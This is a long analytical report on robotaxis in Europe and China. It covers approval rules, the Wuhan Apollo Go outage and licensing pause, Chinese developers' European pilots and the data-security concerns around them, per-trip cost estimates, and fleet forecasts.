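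Cabin cameras film fewer people, and the operator can inform them in the app before they book. In a vehicle without a driver, it is easy to justify a camera that switches on when a passenger calls for help, but hard to justify one that records every conversation. However, the London Assembly worries about illness and assaults during rides, and the obvious response is more monitoring, so operators cannot fully satisfy both privacy and safety concerns.

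Some data storage is compulsory. Section 1g of the German Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to record data such as the vehicle's position, its speed and when a supervisor approved a manoeuvre, and the KBA can ask for this data. The UN rules will also require manufacturers to store safety data. But these duties concern the driving system's behaviour and don't give a company a general right to keep everything its cameras record.

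### Does fragmentation cause the delay?

Carmakers mostly blame differences between national rules. Responding to the June declaration, Marcus Bollig of the VDA, the German carmakers' association, said that Europe must avoid "regulatory island solutions", electrive reported. The VDA wants one European framework for approval, testing and operation, and warned that the declaration alone would not solve the problem. In *Robotaxis*, MOIA's chief executive, Sascha Meyer, also asks for a clear EU framework.

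Expanding can be harder in Europe than in the United States. An American company can spread its engineering costs over many cities in one large market, although state rules differ there too. In Europe, entering a second country can mean a new safety file, another authority and a different division of responsibility. This will be hardest for small developers, which have fewer lawyers and engineers to repeat the work.

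Differences between national rules are a weak explanation for why a first service has not launched. Germany alone has more than 80 million people and has had a driverless-vehicle law since 2021. A company with an approved van could have opened a driverless service in Munich or Hamburg whatever the rules in Spain, and the cap would have left it plenty of room. MOIA has concentrated on Germany and is still waiting because its vehicle does not have approval.

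The regulators' argument for caution is that vehicles should be checked before they reach the road. In a January 2026 answer to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said that vehicles may enter the EU market only after certification. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in when something goes wrong. Waymo grew much faster under that system, but its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses before an investigation and a recall. European inspectors might have found that fault beforehand, since a stopped bus is an obvious thing to test, but they would have been less likely to foresee a pickup being towed backwards at an angle.

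This is why robotaxis need monitoring after launch as well as approval before it, and the UN rules include both. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls those rules the beginning of a framework and warns against treating them as a final verdict on the technology. Richard Damm, who chaired the UN working group behind the rules, told AFP that bringing in all the large markets had involved no compromise on safety.

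If one authority tested a driving system thoroughly and the others accepted the result, Europe could avoid much repeated work without lowering the safety standard. Local authorities would still have to decide where the vehicles may pick people up and how many the streets can handle. The Commission's repeated postponements are harder to defend on safety grounds, because companies can plan for a strict requirement much more easily than for one that was due in 2024 and has yet to appear.

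## What do Wuhan's driverless taxis show, and how are Chinese firms entering Europe?

Germany passed its law on driverless vehicles in 2021 and still had no driverless taxi service five years later. In China, Baidu, best known for its search engine, began selling driverless taxi rides in Wuhan in August 2022, four years before the national legislature first debated a traffic bill covering self-driving cars. Wuhan therefore has more experience with driverless taxis than any European city, including a night in March 2026 when about a hundred of them stopped at once.

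### Apollo Go before the outage

Baidu's Apollo Go service started in Wuhan with five cars that ran only in the daytime and within 13 square kilometres. By 2024 it had more than 400 cars there, according to Sixth Tone's *In Wuhan, Robotaxis Put China’s Self-Driving Ambitions to the Test*, and low fares had made it popular. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) puts the operating area at 3,000 square kilometres, almost twice the size of Greater London.

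The size of the area is a little misleading, because a service can cover a huge area and still avoid many of the hardest streets. Apollo Go keeps its cars inside a digital boundary, or geofence, which in 2024 left out the most central districts. Riders going to the busy Guanggu pedestrian street had to get out kilometres away. Lahiri describes a similar pattern across China, with robotaxis mainly in pilot areas and suburbs.

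The cars drove cautiously. Sixth Tone's reporters rode in one that drove through an empty tunnel at under 30 kilometres per hour, and another that followed a bicycle instead of overtaking it. Residents nicknamed them "simple-minded radishes", a pun on the service's Chinese name, and complained to the city about slow cars in fast lanes. Deng Zhidong, a professor at Tsinghua University, said developers had chosen this style because more aggressive driving would cause more accidents.

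A safety operator sat in the front on some trips, while on others the front seats were empty and a remote operator supervised. Shu Zhan, who drives for a ride-hailing service in Wuhan, said people still had to sort out many minor problems, so Baidu could not leave the cars unattended as the service grew.

By early 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go was one of the two largest robotaxi services in the world. It completed 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter, with more than 350,000 in its busiest week, according to RTTNews. Baidu (2026) described the growth as triple-digit. These figures cover all of Apollo Go's cities, and Baidu does not appear to publish a separate count for Wuhan, the service's largest operation.

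Katanich reports the company's figure of roughly 3,000 vehicles for the whole fleet, while Bloomberg wrote in April of "hundreds". The higher figure is more believable, because with fewer than 1,000 cars, each would have had to complete at least 50 rides a day in the busiest week.

Baidu also claims a very good safety record, with one crash serious enough to set off an airbag every 12 million kilometres or more, according to AlphaSense's *Baidu Inc Earnings*. Unlike Waymo's figures, this one comes without a comparison with human drivers. An airbag count would also miss most of what went wrong in March, because the cars were standing still.

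### The night of 31 March

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) said at least 100 cars had stopped. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some were on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers waited for up to two hours.

The doors still opened, but GDN Online reported that heavy traffic made some passengers hesitate to get out. One of them, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that a 20-minute journey had taken nearly two hours (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Lu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, and customer service did not answer repeated calls. Baidu offered Lu the ride for free, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

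Among other passengers, one reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button and walked away, according to FintecDaily. Another said the system kept hanging up and that it took more than 20 calls to the official number to get through. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

Police blamed a suspected "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), states the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were.

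The hundred simultaneous breakdowns almost certainly had a shared cause. If 500 cars each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given evening, Baidu would expect one breakdown every two evenings. The cause could have been the network, the servers or a software update. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to make the findings public, but neither Baidu nor the authorities had published an explanation by early September.

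The cars responded badly to being cut off, whatever the cause. A live lane on an elevated road is rarely a safe place to stop, and Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. The weakness comes from running a large fleet that depends on remote help. It is not limited to Chinese software, since Waymo's cars also blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut.

Apollo Go had run into problems in Wuhan before. In July 2024 several of its cars stalled and caused a traffic jam, and in August a map fault interrupted the service, according to FintecDaily.

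### The licensing pause and the partial return

On 1 April Baidu's customer service confirmed that the company had stopped taking bookings throughout Wuhan. At the end of the month Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which meant companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). Three national agencies had also told cities with robotaxis to review their safety.

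Reuters could not immediately verify the pause, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, but the later resumption fits Bloomberg's account. Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. So the government shut down one company in one city and elsewhere only stopped the industry from expanding.

The national review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again in July, according to Bloomberg's report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Momenta received one of the first permits, for tests in Shenzhen. Residents of Wuhan posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers. Most of the fleet was still under covers in remote car parks on 9 July, according to the 凤凰网 commentary.

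凤凰网 reported in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) that passengers could book rides again in three Wuhan districts by 3 August. Riders got cars in the city's economic development zone, but some in Caidian district waited a long time without finding one, and the busiest central areas stayed closed. On 18 August Baidu changed its terms so that anyone who books accepts network failures, hacking and power faults as known risks. The change may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but it doesn't stop cars from blocking the road.

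New rules deal with the problem more directly. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that in August China published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The draft completed in June requires a car to handle a weak connection or a loss of remote help by itself. The traffic bill, which had its first reading on 25 August, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences committed while the software is driving, and would require a company that blames something else to prove it.

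Chinese cities continued to issue permits in the autumn. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reported that the carmaker Xpeng received a licence in October to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou. Cities issue permits in stages, from road tests to trial services, and this licence is the last major stage before full commercial approval.

Apollo Go kept growing outside Wuhan. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and that driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the previous quarter. That is about 1.6 million miles a week, compared with more than 4 million for Waymo's similarly sized fleet in April. The limited service in Wuhan probably explains part of the gap. Baidu does not appear to have announced a full return to the city by early December.

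### Why is China ahead of Europe?

The evidence is strongest for support from local governments. By 2024 Wuhan had opened 3,379 kilometres of road to self-driving trials, which Sixth Tone called the most in the world. According to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026), Shenzhen has since revised its rules to encourage driverless testing and was considering whether to open the entire city. Bork's *How Beijing and Wuhan compete in autonomous driving* describes Beijing and Wuhan as rivals for leadership and says that Beijing allowed empty driver's seats on its city highways, while Wuhan offered fleet operators more opportunities.

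Trial zones are also part of the explanation, and the evidence for them is nearly as good. They let companies carry passengers under local rules before a national law existed. Wuhan's guideline, for example, already made the owner or manager of a self-driving car responsible after an accident. Germany also limits driverless cars to approved areas. The important difference is that Chinese cities let companies gain driverless experience in such areas much earlier. City officials can also stop a service overnight, as happened to Baidu in April.

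Cheap vehicles help too. Baidu says its purpose-built robotaxi, the RT6, costs less than $30,000, which is plausible given China's large electric-car industry. A low price helps a company expand once it has permission to operate, but it doesn't explain why a city allows driverless cars.

The argument from dense demand is weaker. FintecDaily gives a peak of 20 rides per car per day in Wuhan. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides with about 3,000 cars work out to roughly 24 per car per day, in American cities that are mostly much less dense. Apollo Go also left out Wuhan's most crowded districts, and its low fares make it hard to tell how many people would have paid a normal price.

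Lahiri also says Chinese consumers trust driverless cars more, but cites no survey or other figure. Millions of people have chosen to ride in them, but many others have objected. In 2024 residents of Wuhan protested against Apollo Go because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and regulators froze new permits for several months that winter to calm the public. The 2026 pause was therefore at least the second that Baidu's cars had caused.

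Some drivers were afraid of the cars themselves. Shu told Sixth Tone that drivers kept their distance because they would have nobody to talk to after a collision. Another ride-hailing driver, Wu, expected robotaxis to spread whatever anyone thought of them and said "concerns and complaints mean nothing". The permit freeze suggests Wu was too pessimistic, although it delayed the cars by only a few months.

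Accidents have damaged trust as well. In July 2024 an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light, setting off a national argument online. In December 2025 a robotaxi run by another company, Hello, trapped a pedestrian underneath it in Zhuzhou, and Hello suspended its service there. There seems to have been public opposition to robotaxis in China, which officials tolerated up to a point.

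### Chinese software on European roads

Chinese developers have entered Europe with far smaller fleets than they run at home. Pony.ai had about 1,700 vehicles in June and wanted 3,500 by the end of the year, while WeRide had around 1,000, according to The News. None of their European services had more than a handful of cars. The table shows how far each had got by early December 2026. A dash marks a detail that is missing or does not yet apply.

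| Place | Companies | Do passengers ride? | Do they pay? | Safety driver aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb, regular service | Pony.ai, Verne, Uber | Yes, since 8 April | Yes | Yes |
| Zagreb, test rides | Pony.ai, Verne | Invited passengers, since 10 September | – | No |
| Munich | Momenta, Uber | Yes, since 18 November | No | Yes |
| London | Baidu, Lyft, Uber | No, tests since 28 July | – | Yes |
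| Eastern Switzerland | Baidu, Swiss Post | No public rides reported | – | Expected |
| Madrid | WeRide, Uber | No public rides reported | – | Expected |

Pony.ai is ahead. Five months after starting supervised commercial rides in Zagreb, it began driverless test rides there, but only for guests on a fixed route. It is also preparing a pilot with Stellantis in Luxembourg.

Momenta moved at a similar speed in Munich. Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026) reported in July that tests in Munich had already started, and the first free rides came within about four months of the report. The rides are supervised, but they let the public there try Momenta's software before Waymo's.

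Baidu is testing robotaxis in Brent, in north-west London. It and Lyft aim to remove the drivers during 2027 if regulators agree, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) names both Uber and Lyft as partners in the tests. Uber is therefore helping Baidu prepare for London, where Uber also runs Wayve's cars.

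Baidu may have an unusual advantage in London because it has also tested in Hong Kong, where traffic drives on the left. Global Times' *World’s first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026) reported that Baidu began trials there on 27 July, on the airport island, with no one at the wheel. The tests should help with British junctions and lane positions, but they are less useful preparation for Brent's parked vans and pedestrians, since airport roads have few of either.

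In Switzerland, Baidu works with PostBus, Swiss Post's bus company. The two began testing on public roads in June, according to FintecDaily. WeRide's Madrid project is the least publicly documented, and the companies do not appear to have opened it to passengers by December.

### Security and data

Critics of Chinese robotaxis worry that the Chinese authorities could demand the cars' recordings of streets and passengers, because Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work. They also worry that someone who controlled the developer's servers might be able to stop a whole fleet, because the developer can send software updates and instructions to its cars.

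Both concerns are plausible. Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan carried a notice telling passengers that the service recorded their voices and images. The outage showed that a fleet can block main roads across a city at once. Nobody has presented evidence that it was deliberate, but a saboteur could try to cause the same disruption. Baidu's terms now list hacking among the risks.

China has the same worries about foreign cars. In 2021 it restricted Teslas at some military sites because of their cameras, and it requires carmakers to store important data from Chinese roads in China.

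The United States has gone furthest in restricting Chinese driving software. In January 2025 its Commerce Department adopted a rule that bans cars with automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with the 2027 model year. Europe has no equivalent ban on robotaxis, and authorities in several European countries have allowed Chinese software on public roads. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict suppliers it considers high-risk, but the proposal has no legal force.

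Trials in Britain need no special permission, so Baidu's tests in Brent do not show that the government has examined and accepted the security risk. A decision on a driverless permit would be a better indication of its position. British newspapers reported in 2025 that the Ministry of Defence had told staff to keep cars with Chinese components away from some sensitive sites, which suggests that parts of the government already take the risk seriously.

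Chinese developers usually reply that they follow local privacy law and store data in the region where they collect it. Their partnerships add some protection, because a local partner can keep passengers' names and payment details from the developer. Verne runs the fleet in Zagreb, and in London Lyft is to oversee bookings and daily operations while Baidu supplies the cars and technical support.

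Storing data locally solves only part of the problem, because engineers in another country can still read it remotely. In May 2025 the Irish data regulator fined TikTok €530 million after staff in China remotely accessed European users' data without adequate safeguards. The same concern could arise if Baidu's engineers in China need video from London to investigate a fault. To address it convincingly, Baidu would need to let outside inspectors check who can open the recordings, who can send commands to the cars, and whether the cars can still park safely when the connection fails. That last check would be worth applying to Waymo and Wayve too.

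### Competition for Wayve

Chinese developers threaten Wayve most in driverless experience, where it is weakest. By mid-2026, Baidu had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) without anyone at the wheel. Much of that distance was on wide suburban roads at modest speeds, so it does not prove that Apollo Go would cope with central London, but Baidu has encountered many rare situations that Wayve may not have seen.

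Baidu's troubles also give Wayve an opportunity. The map fault that interrupted Apollo Go in 2024 would not have the same effect on Wayve's software, which drives without a detailed map. But a network failure could still interrupt its service if its cars relied on remote staff for help when stuck, so Wayve's design does not automatically protect it from an incident like the one in Wuhan.

Security rules could help Wayve more than any technical difference. If Europe copied the American ban, Uber would lose its software suppliers in Zagreb, Munich and Madrid, and Stellantis would lose Pony.ai in Luxembourg. Both would have good reason to offer Wayve better terms. But Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia would compete for the same contracts, and the EU might not treat a British company as a domestic supplier. Without a ban, Wayve has to persuade Uber to choose its software over Chinese systems that Uber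 is already testing.

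## Can robotaxis pay in Europe, and who would earn the money?

A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary Uber because the operator pays for both the driver and the self-driving equipment. Without the driver, a ride could cost well under a normal London or Munich fare, but only if the fleet is large and the cars stay busy. Most of the profit would probably go to the software developer or the owner of the app, whichever is harder to replace, and the carmaker's share looks small.

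### The cost of one trip

The vehicle cost per trip is the car's price divided by the trips it makes in its lifetime. At 20 trips a day for five years, a car makes 36,500 trips. A $200,000 car costs about $5.48 a trip and a $50,000 car about $1.37, ignoring interest and resale value.

*Robotaxis*, the St. Gallen report, puts the price at over $200,000 per vehicle, but that estimate dates from 2024. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, Waymo has cut its vehicle cost from more than $100,000 to around $70,000, or $1.92 a trip. Wayve's cars may cost even less because they have only six cameras and one radar, according to InsideEVs, although a driverless version would also need backup systems. Twenty trips a day is ambitious for a new service, though Apollo Go and Waymo have both reached it.

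The companies do not appear to have published their other costs in London or Munich, so the rest of this calculation uses illustrative assumptions:

- Each trip covers 6 kilometres with a passenger and 4 kilometres empty, and the car makes two trips an hour.
- Staff cost $25 an hour, and one remote worker looks after ten driverless cars.
- Cleaning and parking cost $25 a day, insurance $10,000 a year, and maintenance 10 cents per kilometre.
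- The car uses 2.5 kilowatt-hours per trip at 40 cents each. Half a kilowatt-hour of that runs the computers and sensors, which can draw more than a kilowatt, according to the International Energy Agency.

| Cost per trip | Safety driver, $200,000 car | Safety driver, $50,000 car | Driverless, $200,000 car | Driverless, $50,000 car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $5.48 | $1.37 | $5.48 | $1.37 |
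| Safety driver | $12.50 | $12.50 | – | – |
| Remote staff | – | – | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Cleaning and parking | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Charging | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Insurance | $1.37 | $1.37 | $1.37 | $1.37 |
| Maintenance | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $22.60 | $18.49 | $11.35 | $7.24 |

Wayve's rides in London cost about the same as an ordinary Uber, and Momenta's in Munich are free. Suppose a 6-kilometre trip in an ordinary Uber costs $20 in either city. At that fare, the expensive car with a safety driver loses $2.60 a trip, while the cheap one leaves $1.51 to cover tax, the app, the software and office staff at all the companies involved.

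### Which input matters most?

The safety driver is by far the largest cost. Removing the driver saves $11.25 a trip even after paying for remote staff, while switching from the expensive car to the cheap one saves $4.11. The International Energy Agency likewise found that the driver accounts for over half the cost of a standard taxi service.

The saving depends on how many cars each remote worker can handle. The cost per trip is $4.17 with one worker for every three cars, $1.25 with one for every ten, and $0.42 with one for every 30. An operator therefore gets most of the benefit once each worker handles ten cars.

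Profit also depends on the number of trips. If the driverless $200,000 car makes only ten trips a day and its daily costs stay the same, each trip costs $20.70, more than the fare. The $50,000 car would cost $12.48 a trip, so a cheaper car partly protects the operator against losses on days with few trips.

Empty running mainly reduces the number of trips a car can make. Four empty kilometres cost only about 72 cents in electricity and wear, but they take up time in which the car could carry passengers.

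### Why robotaxis cost so much more today

According to BCG's *Here at Last*, running a robotaxi initially costs around $5 to $10 per kilometre. At that rate, a 6-kilometre trip would cost $30 to $60, far more than any total in the table. All About Industries quotes a McKinsey estimate of $8 per mile, or about $5 per kilometre. *Robotaxis* gives the same range as BCG, so its estimate may not be independent.

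Much of the difference probably comes from costs that a company must pay however few cars it runs. BCG estimates that starting a commercial service in a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million, mostly for software, connectivity and digital mapping. The same spending in London, spread over five years, would add $27 to $55 to every trip with 15 cars, but 41 to 82 cents with 1,000 cars. Fleet size can therefore matter even more to the service as a whole than the safety driver.

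Wayve should be able to spend less than this because it doesn't need detailed maps, but it doesn't appear to have published a cost per city. If its costs are much lower, it could afford to serve cities that are too small for Waymo.

BCG thinks an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably in 10 to 15 cities, to break even on its operations, and that this could take about seven years. Uber and Wayve plan to serve about that many cities but have roughly a thousandth of the vehicles. Breaking even on operations also does not repay the cost of developing the software, and some companies spent more than $10 billion on research and development before their commercial launch.

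There is some evidence that individual cars can pay for themselves. Pony.ai says it has broken even per vehicle in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to *Robotaxis*. But BCG puts operating costs in China 30% to 50% lower than in the West, and expects Europe to be slightly more expensive than the United States at first because of its energy prices, wages and rules.

### How the alliance would divide a fare

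Under the June memorandum, Stellantis would sell vehicles, Wayve would supply the software and Uber would bring in the riders. Uber also owns the London fleet. The companies do not appear to have said how they would split the fares.

For the driverless $50,000 car, the vehicle accounts for $1.37 of the $20 fare and other running costs for $5.87, which leaves $12.76. If Uber's app took a quarter of the fare, or $5, the remaining $7.76 would have to cover tax, Wayve's licence fee, overheads and the fleet owner's profit.

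Stellantis would in effect receive the $1.37, but it would have to pay for parts and labour out of it. With a profit margin of 8%, it would earn about 11 cents a trip. But it gets its money when it sells the car, and loses nothing if the car then sits idle. Taxis also wear out quickly, so a successful service would keep buying replacements.

Counterpoint Research, which sells market forecasts to the industry, is more optimistic about carmakers' prospects. Its *Global Robotaxi L4 Vehicle Sales Market to Reach $54 Billion by 2035* models fleet growth, vehicle use and costs in four regions, and suggests that purpose-built robotaxis could become one of carmakers' most profitable segments if they bring down the cost.

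It is less clear how Wayve would be paid. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve licenses its software directly to carmakers, so Stellantis could pay a fee for each car and add it to the price. Alternatively, Uber could pay Wayve for each trip or kilometre. A fee per car would bring Wayve money sooner, but a fee per trip would earn it more if the service did well. Trip fees would bring in very little while the fleet is small. At $1 a trip, 15 cars making 20 trips a day would earn Wayve about $110,000 a year.

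Owning the fleet gives Uber control but also most of the risk, which its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, does not want to carry forever. In Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he said Uber could use its own money early on to establish the economics, after which private equity or public funds would own the cars, much as property funds own hotels.

Natixis CIB's *The Tectonics of Robotaxis* explains why it may take a while for lenders to finance robotaxis as they do aircraft and ships. Lenders finance those partly because they can resell them if the borrower fails. Robotaxis have no such second-hand market, few technical standards and too little accident data for insurers to price the risk well. A used robotaxi may also be worth little to a buyer who cannot license its software.

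The Next Web's *Uber says it's building "the world's largest platform for autonomous vehicles"* reports that Uber will commit more than $10 billion to autonomous vehicles, mostly through stakes in its partners and support for their fleets. The article also cites a Financial Times figure of 120,000 vehicles in at least 15 cities. At $70,000 each, the cars alone would cost $8.4 billion, so Uber would need outside owners for many of them unless it spends much more. Its nearer target, announced in November, is more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026).

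Waymo's model is simpler because the company supplies both the driving software and the app, so it does not have to share the fare with a software supplier or a ride-hailing company. It still has to buy cars, pay Moove to look after them in London, and cover the full cost of developing the software and attracting riders.

### Who could replace whom?

Uber can choose between several software developers in Europe. In Munich alone it has two, Momenta and the Israeli company Autobrains. Uber announced the Autobrains programme subject to German approval, according to The Next Web's *Uber picks Munich for its next robotaxi push, with Autobrains and Nvidia*. Nvidia (2026) said on 1 June that the programme would launch later that year. Uber and Autobrains do not appear to have carried passengers in Munich by early December.

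Autobrains is a small rival with a pitch close to Wayve's. Its approach is meant to need fewer expensive sensors and less computing power, according to Reuters' *Autonomous driving firm Autobrains eyes robotaxi growth in Europe, CEO says*. The Next Web describes the Munich plan as a test of whether robotaxis are cheaper without specially built cars. Autobrains will use Nvidia's Hyperion platform, as Wayve is to do in France, which should make it easier for Uber to compare their prices.

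InsideEVs lists Lucid, Rivian, Volkswagen and Nissan among Uber's other carmaker partners, so Stellantis would have to compete with them on price, durability and delivery dates.

But Uber's position is weaker when a developer's software already works without a driver. Waymo is ending its exclusive arrangements with Uber in Atlanta and Austin by early 2028, and increasingly sells rides through its own app. In San Francisco, it overtook Lyft in 2025 to become the city's second most-used ride-hailing service, according to the International Energy Agency. Khosrowshahi replies that Uber's trip growth in San Francisco and Phoenix has been accelerating. That suggests robotaxis can expand the market, but it doesn't show that Uber would keep its share if Waymo had enough cars to meet demand.

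Wayve can't do what Waymo did until it has proved that its software can drive without a human driver. After that, approval could strengthen its bargaining position with Uber. Regulators assess a vehicle together with its driving system, so Uber could not replace Wayve's software in an approved car without a new assessment, though it could still buy different cars for its next city.

Wayve's other protection is income from driver assistance in private cars. Nissan plans to sell cars with Wayve's system from fiscal year 2027, and Stellantis from 2028. If carmakers paid Wayve $500 per car for 200,000 cars a year, it would earn $100 million a year, as much as from about 13,700 robotaxis at $1 a trip. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a successful driver-assistance business could let Wayve refuse a poor robotaxi deal.

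### How many robotaxis will there be?

BCG's forecast, apparently from around the start of 2026, takes into account how long it takes to enter a city, how fast fleets can grow, where robotaxis make sense, who will ride in them and when they become profitable. Its base scenario has about 850,000 robotaxis in China, 350,000 in the United States and 120,000 in Europe by 2035, or 1.32 million across the three regions. Katanich's Euronews article gives these regional figures alongside a global total of 3 million, but that total comes from BCG's optimistic scenario.

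| Source | Published | Global fleet in 2035 | Average yearly growth needed from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | Around early 2026 | 700,000 to 3 million | 56% to 81% |
| International Energy Agency | 2026 | 700,000 to 3 million | 56% to 81% |
| Macquarie | – | 3 million | 83% |
| Goldman Sachs | April 2026 | About 6 million | 96% |

Gasgoo's *Macquarie* reports the Macquarie forecast, and the last row is from Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026). The growth rates start from a 2025 fleet of 8,000 for the first two rows and 7,000 for the others.

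The matching ranges from BCG and the International Energy Agency do not strongly confirm each other, because both may come largely from BCG's work. The agency reports a range of "estimates" and expects the cars to be concentrated in 40 to 80 cities, the same number of cities as in a 2025 World Economic Forum report prepared with BCG. BCG, Macquarie and Goldman Sachs also sell advice or financial services to companies and investors who might act on such forecasts.

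The global fleet would have to almost double every year for a decade to reach Goldman's figure. It more than doubled in 2025, but doubling a fleet of a few thousand cars is much easier than adding 3 million in a year.

If Europe ends 2026 with 50 robotaxis carrying passengers, its fleet would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year to reach 120,000 by the end of 2035. BCG says operators currently add only 250 to 300 cars a year in a city. A service that started in 2027 and added 300 cars a year in one city would have 2,700 by the end of 2035, so Europe would need about 44 such services to reach 120,000. BCG expects expansion to speed up, and its forecast depends on that.

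Even 120,000 is not a huge number for a continent, since London alone has more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026).

Earlier forecasts give another reason for caution. *Robotaxis* notes that ten years ago people expected autonomous vehicles on public roads by 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. Forecasters then had no large driverless services to learn from. Today's forecasters can learn from Waymo's and Baidu's, so they are better informed about American and Chinese cities, but they still have almost no evidence from driverless rides in Europe.

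### Competition from buses and trains

Many Europeans already have a cheap way to get around. *Robotaxis*, a report the Institute for Mobility made with Mobileye, says robotaxis probably add limited benefit in cities with plenty of transport options. This conclusion deserves some weight because Mobileye would gain from a more favourable one.

BCG expects public transport to remain "largely complementary" to robotaxis, but its own fare estimate makes that doubtful. It thinks fares could fall to about 80 cents per kilometre, so a 6-kilometre ride would cost $4.80. For two people that is $2.40 each, which is not far from a London bus fare, and couples and families might well switch. To charge that little, the operator would need to cut its costs further, since even the cheapest trip in the table above costs $7.24.

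Season tickets are harder for robotaxis to compete with. Germany's Deutschlandticket, a pass for local and regional transport, costs €63 a month in 2026. A passholder in Munich pays nothing extra for another train journey, whereas €63 would buy about 15 robotaxi rides even at $4.80 each. Robotaxis would have a better chance late at night, with luggage, or on routes that trains don't serve.

Robotaxis could also attract car owners. All About Industries describes a comparison for a city of about 690,000 people, in which owning a car becomes cheaper than ride-hailing once someone travels 2,000 miles a year. Robotaxis could raise that threshold to 7,500 miles if their costs fall as hoped. But the International Energy Agency expects little effect beyond ride-hailing before 2035.

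Robotaxis also need people who are willing to ride in them. In BCG's survey of more than 9,000 consumers, 30% to 35% of Americans and Europeans were interested in robotaxis, while All About Industries reports 11% for Germany. The survey questions may have differed, but neither result suggests that most Germans are interested.

The World Economic Forum expects Europe to favour small pilots and shuttles connected to public transport until at least 2030. According to *Robotaxis*, the countryside would benefit most, since buses are rare there, but few companies want to operate there because trips are longer and there are fewer customers. The paper suggests including such services in subsidised public transport. A transit authority would then pay for the rides, as in MOIA's model, and might already have its own booking app. Stellantis could still sell it vans and Wayve could still license the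 software, but Uber would have much less to offer.
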